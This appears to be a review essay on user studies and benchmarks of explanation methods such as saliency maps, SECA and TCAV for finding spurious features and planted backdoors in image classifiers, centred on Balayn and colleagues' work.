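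The global page gave participants another way to look for bugs, because it listed features whether or not they had led to errors. Five participants used it to review what the classifier had learned, and quickly became suspicious of "cactus" and "water". This is the study's best evidence for SECA's approach, because a developer who starts from errors has no reason to open the merganser pictures, but anyone who reads the list will see "water". However, the developer has to decide to read the list, and most participants found the matrix a more natural place to start.

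Explanations also led people to wrong conclusions. One participant decided after a few pictures that the classifier had a general colour bias, then looked at other species just to confirm it. The participant never worked out which colours and species were affected, and stopped looking for other bugs. Some people assumed that whatever the maps highlighted in correct predictions must be relevant, so they dismissed the features highlighted in wrong predictions. This reasoning fails when the classifier is right for the wrong reason. Others were misled by concepts that scored well on the global page but occurred in very few pictures.

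Few participants questioned the explanations. Two asked how the saliency maps were computed, and none considered that some of the highlighted pixels might be noise, although SmoothGrad's maps contain some. Four questioned whether the global explanations were faithful to the classifier, including whether an annotator's name for a highlighted area matches what the classifier uses, such as the area's colour, texture or shape. These are the main weaknesses of SECA, so most participants relied on its output without knowing where it was likely to be wrong.

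### The missing comparison

No group in the study worked without explanations, so it is unclear whether participants needed them to diagnose explicit failures. The confusion matrix, the pictures and the wiki, which participants also had, may be enough for that. For example, someone who sees that the classifier confuses grosbeaks with goldfinches, and that the misclassified grosbeaks are yellow, would have little need for a saliency map.

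*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It describes a way to estimate how useful information is to people by training an algorithm to do their task. For the mislabelled-data bug in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, an algorithm given the model's predictions but no saliency maps detected the bug with more than 95% accuracy, so explanations had almost nothing to add. Explanations can help more with implicit failures, but participants in the bird study tended to overlook those.

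Balayn and colleagues made one comparison with people who had fewer explanations. In the earlier interviews, most practitioners did not check their suspicions, while participants with the probe often did. The researchers concluded that a variety of explanations encourages more thorough work. But the probe's users also had a real model and could open more pictures with a click, either of which might have had the same effect.

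Other researchers have used stronger designs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) tested a bug-finding tool on 40 people, with a simpler version of the tool as a baseline. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which three groups learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw explanations, one saw none, and one saw maps that marked whatever was visually striking, regardless of the classifier. The uninformative maps made people perform worse than having no maps. A fair test of the probe would therefore need to allow for explanations doing harm, especially when so few users question them.

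Balayn and colleagues set out to explore how people might use explanations, and their observations of what people did and where they went wrong are valuable even without a control group. But the claim that the explanations caused people to find more bugs requires a comparison with people who didn't have them.

### Better interfaces or more automation?

Balayn and colleagues were surprised by how far people got with simple explanations. SECA's scores are basic statistics, but participants who were new to them still found them hard to interpret. The researchers concluded that more complex explanation methods were not urgent, since practitioners would struggle to use them and might trust them too much. They thought it more useful to develop interactive interfaces that suggest next steps and warn about common misinterpretations.

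Hints from the researchers helped participants, which strongly supports providing guidance. The evidence on interactivity is more mixed. Participants liked being able to sort and filter explanations and move quickly between pictures, and a third asked for more features like these, but only half used the query page, which required them to come up with their own questions.

Later experiments also suggest that the type of interaction matters. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, 24 people tried mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. They preferred explanations that named or located a bird part under the cursor to static ones. They could also change the bird's features and see how the prediction changed, a what-if test that Balayn's probe could only approximate. Half found this overwhelming, partly because the six editable parts gave 64 possible pictures, but six people used it to correct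 a misunderstanding of a static explanation. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), users decided whether to accept a bird classifier's predictions, and letting them direct its attention to parts of the picture did not always make their decisions more accurate. Neither experiment asked people to find bugs, so Balayn and colleagues' advice remains plausible but largely untested.

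Several participants wanted software that would compare the classifier's features with expert knowledge and show them only the suspicious ones. Balayn and colleagues argued that extensive automation was neither possible nor desirable. They wrote that a feature's relevance can be ambiguous, and gave their own cactus as an example. Gila woodpeckers nest in cacti, so a cactus is some evidence for the species even though it isn't part of the bird. They also feared that an automatic tool would become another black box, which users would trust as readily as they had trusted the explanations.

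These are good reasons not to let software decide what counts as a bug, but they are weaker objections to a shortlist of possible bugs that a person would still have to judge. A tool that flagged "water" under a species with high accuracy would remind people that a correct prediction can hide a problem, as the researchers had to do in the sessions.

Balayn comes closer to this view in her thesis. She describes the participants' diagnosis process as "not completely successful" and proposes a common format for the features a model should use and those it has learned, so that software could compare them and suggest where to look. She also calls for comparing developers who debug with explanations to fully automatic methods.

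Automatic tools have since become more capable, but tests of them with users rarely address that comparison. *DEXTER* (2025) presents a method that generates images and written explanations of what a classifier relies on. For the class "dog sled", it showed that none of the classifier's five most important features included a sled, an implicit failure of the sort people overlook. The 100 crowd workers in its user study did not search for bugs, but judged how well the images matched the areas the classifier focused on. *HiBug2* (2025) comes closer to Balayn's task, with a tool that groups a classifier's errors by shared attributes. Four practitioners used it to look for groups of failures, which is too few people for firm conclusions. Because the tool starts from errors, it is also likely to miss cases where the classifier labels a merganser correctly but relies on the water to do so.

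The bird study also relied on an invented scenario, and Balayn acknowledges in the thesis that such scenarios don't always let developers use the methods they would use at work. Adding a control group or improving the tool would not remove this limit. For *Faulty or Ready?*, published the following year, Balayn and colleagues interviewed practitioners about how they check their models.

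## 2022 to 2026: how practitioners check models, and further tests of explanations

For the interview study, Balayn and colleagues asked 18 data scientists, data engineers and software engineers how they would decide whether a model is ready for use. They did not give the participants a tool. Four participants had built a computer vision model only a few times, seven had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more.

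The participants read about a company that wanted to help blind people understand the rooms they live in. As in the bird study, an intern had built a classifier from Google pictures, this time to recognise bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. Participants saw the hypothetical model's accuracy, a confusion matrix and some example pictures with predictions, then described what they would do next, which may differ from what they do at work.

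The pictures contained signs of several flaws. Every living room in the training set had a television and no other room did, so the television could serve as a misleading cue, as the cactus did in the bird study. Cats appeared in every picture of certain classes. Some living rooms that the model mistook for bedrooms contained a sofa that looked like a bed. The training pictures were also polished photographs from the web, while the blind users would be taking their own with ordinary cameras.

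The 18 interviews that shaped the bird probe also involved a scene classifier and covered much the same questions. The two papers may draw on the same interviews, so their agreement about practitioners' habits should count as one piece of evidence.

### What practitioners looked for

Most participants started with the most frequent errors in the confusion matrix. Seventeen of the 18 discussed the features the model had learned, but often late in the session or after noticing something odd while investigating an error. Of those with middle or high experience, 75% discussed searching for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them. This group had 14 people, so the percentage must be approximate. The finding fits the bird study, where participants also needed prompting.

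The most experienced participants worked by elimination, first trying other network designs and training settings and examining the content of the pictures only as a last resort. The least experienced examined the data sooner, but none of them suggested that the model might be using irrelevant features, and some didn't know that features could be wrong. Either group could therefore miss a bug like the television one for a long time.

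These comparisons by experience need some caution, because the paper labels at least seven participants with different levels of experience in different quotations.

Participants had many suspicions but rarely tested them. They usually planned to make a correction, retrain the model and see whether it improved. Only three described another kind of test, in which they would find or edit pictures to show only the suspected feature, or everything except it. One of them, who suspected that the model associated kitchens with the colour white, would mask everything that wasn't white and check whether the score for "kitchen" rose.

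Retraining is slow, and it is also a poor test when the failure is implicit. If every living room in the test set has a television, a model that stops relying on televisions may score the same or worse.

### Four uses for saliency maps

Saliency maps were almost the only explanations that participants mentioned using. Balayn and colleagues identified four purposes:

- **Finding bugs in the data.** Participants looked at what the maps highlighted and asked whether it was relevant to the room. The least experienced considered only this use.
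- **Checking how well the model had fitted the data.** Some experts judged the general shape of the maps. One took very small highlights as a sign of overfitting.
- **Making a final check.** Some participants would look at a random set of maps once they had settled on a model, to confirm that its features were relevant or fair.
- **Communicating with others.** Most used maps to show clients or other colleagues what the model looks at.

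The last two uses are the riskiest. A random set of maps can easily miss a problem that affects few pictures, and a client who sees a highlight in the right place is unlikely to ask how faithful the map is.

At the end of the sessions, the interviewers showed slides with other kinds of explanation. One had statements in the style of SECA, such as "Oven -> Kitchen (0.9)". Only half of the more experienced participants who saw SECA's output could imagine using it. Yet some people had already asked for something similar, such as a statistical summary of the objects in misclassified pictures, or text they could search for features they knew to be problematic. Participants in the bird study did use the lists, which came with a real model and its pictures, so a slide may be a poor way to judge a tool.

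Balayn and colleagues attribute the neglect of research tools to a lack of awareness, and note that none of the participants had taken a course that taught a process for handling failures. Lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation, because many experienced people saw SECA's output and still had no use for it.

### Do odd features matter if the predictions are right?

A few participants never investigated features. They tested the model on new pictures representative of those it would process in use. If it made more errors on these pictures, it might be relying on the wrong features. If it didn't, they saw no problem, even if the features made no sense to a person. Another participant stopped looking at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy.

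This is a reasonable position. A spurious feature causes wrong predictions only when either the feature or its class appears without the other, and a representative test includes such cases about as often as they occur in use. The test also doesn't depend on a saliency map being faithful or on anyone reading it correctly.

Balayn and colleagues reply that the approach depends on what the application requires and on whether developers can collect representative pictures, which contracts or privacy rules may prevent. Their own scenario shows this difficulty, since the intern's pictures all came from the web and only two participants worried about how the model would perform under different conditions in people's homes.

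Even a representative test can hide a serious failure if its result is a single average. Suppose one living room in 50 has no television, and the model fails on all of those and no others. Its accuracy on living rooms would be 98%, above the 95% that one participant wanted for a system that blind people depend on, but it would fail every time in the living room of someone without a television.

### What the thesis concludes

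Balayn's doctoral thesis, also from 2023, brings the three studies together. Balayn concludes that developers can use SECA's output, along with other explanations and expert knowledge, to identify failures and form and test ideas about their causes, and calls this a proof of concept. The summary also describes the debugging in the bird study as successful, though Balayn judges it less favorably later in the thesis.

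In her thesis, Balayn is more cautious about how researchers evaluate explanations. They can plant biases in a model and check an explanation against them, but she considers this enough only for a qualitative judgement. She calls for benchmarks and more user studies, including long-term observation inside organisations.

She also doubts that better tools would be enough. Interviews with 50 developers about fairness and robustness suggested that education, business incentives and the division of responsibility influence how people look for problems. A developer may know how to correct a harmful model but lack the employer's support to do it.

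To judge a model's features, a developer also needs to know which features to expect. The thesis proposes collecting this knowledge with FindItOut, a guessing game in which players ask questions such as whether the other player's card has a certain part. In tests, the facts collected through the game were useful for telling concepts apart and answering common-sense questions, but the tests did not involve finding bugs in an image classifier.

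### Features that nobody suspects

Three studies from 2022 tested explanations on larger collections of flawed models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations reveal a spurious feature that the user has no reason to suspect, a question their 2020 tests had left open.

They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, after adding a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the addition, they inserted it into pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as flawed if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the affected class, and as normal only if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every kind of addition. This check is firmer than the one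 in the SECA experiments, which relied on accuracy on the training pictures.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, with SmoothGrad and with Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network:

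| Comparison | Desired score | SmoothGrad | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's map of a tagged picture, against a mask of the tag | High | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Flawed model's map of an untagged picture, against a normal model's map | Low | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged picture, against a mask of the tag | Low | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, SmoothGrad's scores in the first and third comparisons were 0.76 and 0.73, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it. SECA starts from SmoothGrad maps, so it too could list a tag that the model ignores.

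The second comparison covers the case where a developer has no tagged pictures to look at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning in this case. The results clearly support this for Guided Backpropagation, but SmoothGrad's similarity of 0.39 is weak on their own scale, so its maps did change. That change is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ, or whether a person would notice anything wrong.

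TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it produced fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, its results did not distinguish the flawed models from the normal ones. SECA avoids this problem because nobody has to name the feature in advance, but its sample must still contain pictures that show the feature. All the tested methods did poorly on the blurred background. SECA would probably do poorly on it too, since its annotators draw boxes around recognisable things.

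The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. "Influence" in the table is a method that shows which training pictures most affected a prediction.

| Model and group | No explanation | SmoothGrad | TCAV | Influence |
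|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Normal model, warning | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Flawed model, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flawed model, warning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the flawed model conclusively. The result looks a little better when compared with ratings from people who saw no explanation. Unwarned participants gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they also saw an explanation, a difference they mark as significant. The bird study had no such comparison. However, the effect is small and the medians are erratic, with warned participants who saw no explanation rating the flawed model higher than the normal one.

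Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's scores for named concepts rated the flawed model 2. This is consistent with the bird study, where named concepts and prompts from the researchers both helped. But a low rating shows that someone distrusts a model, while Balayn's participants had to name the cause and propose a correction.

### Information that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. They proposed replacing the person with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a flawed model. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

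For each planted artifact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 72 to 83% of the time when given saliency maps and 80 to 89% of the time when given influential training examples. Even when a picture came from the affected class but didn't contain the artifact, the classifier was right 84 to 90% of the time using saliency maps.

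The maps therefore contained traces of the flaw that the pictures did not show. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information people cannot perceive, and that researchers should look for ways to extract it. But their classifier was trained on correctly labelled explanations from 70 models with the same artifact, whereas a developer usually has one model and no labels.

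### Twenty-four anomalous models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, also left people out and tested a wider range of flaws. They collected 24 ResNet-50 networks with unusual training, along with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting point. For each picture, they calculated an anomaly score:

A = average distance from the model's explanation to the 12 normal ones / average distance among the 12 normal ones

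The distance is designed to match how different two images look to people. Dividing by the variation among normal models provides a standard of comparison, which the similarity scores above lacked. A method detected an anomalous model if the model's average score over 50 pictures was higher than every normal model's.

Four of the five methods were kinds of saliency map. The fifth, Caricatures, generates an image that exaggerates what one layer of the network responds to in a picture. All five detected nearly every model whose training had clearly reduced its accuracy. They did much worse on subtler flaws:

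| Method | Spurious class numbers (4 models) | Backdoors (6) | Class missing from training (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is most similar to the cactus example. Denain and Steinhardt printed the number of the correct class in the corner of 10% to 100% of the training pictures. A backdoor is a planted trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in a picture. No method was good at detecting both backdoors and reliance on the printed numbers, so a developer who doesn't know which flaw to expect can't know which method to choose.

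Integrated Gradients detected all four models with spurious numbers even though the 50 test pictures had no numbers on them. This supports Cardozo and colleagues' argument that a map can show traces of a feature that isn't in the picture. The failures on missing classes are less informative than they look, because 50 random pictures from 1,000 classes would rarely include one from the missing class.

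In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 ordinary pictures with 40 on which the model behaved abnormally, and measured how often an abnormal picture had a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5, and 54% of the results fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The saliency methods detected pictures with a backdoor trigger almost perfectly, but for pictures from a missing class, only 2 of 33 results exceeded 0.7.

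The researchers made the tests easy on purpose, so that a failure would be stronger evidence than a success. The tests included 12 normal models for comparison, which real developers rarely have, and half of the backdoored models had the trigger in 30 to 50% of their training pictures.

The results are a reason for caution about judging a model by the general look of its saliency maps, as some experts in Balayn's interviews did, because the maps changed most reliably when accuracy had already fallen. The study cannot show whether a person would have found the subtler flaws by examining the highlighted areas, which the bird study tested.

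### Explanations for other people

In her thesis, Balayn called for research on people besides developers who need to understand a model, including domain experts, users and those affected by its decisions. Some of her other work also looks beyond developers. With Nannini and Smith, she reviewed how policy documents in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom deal with explainability. Another study examined what people along the supply chain for language models need explained.
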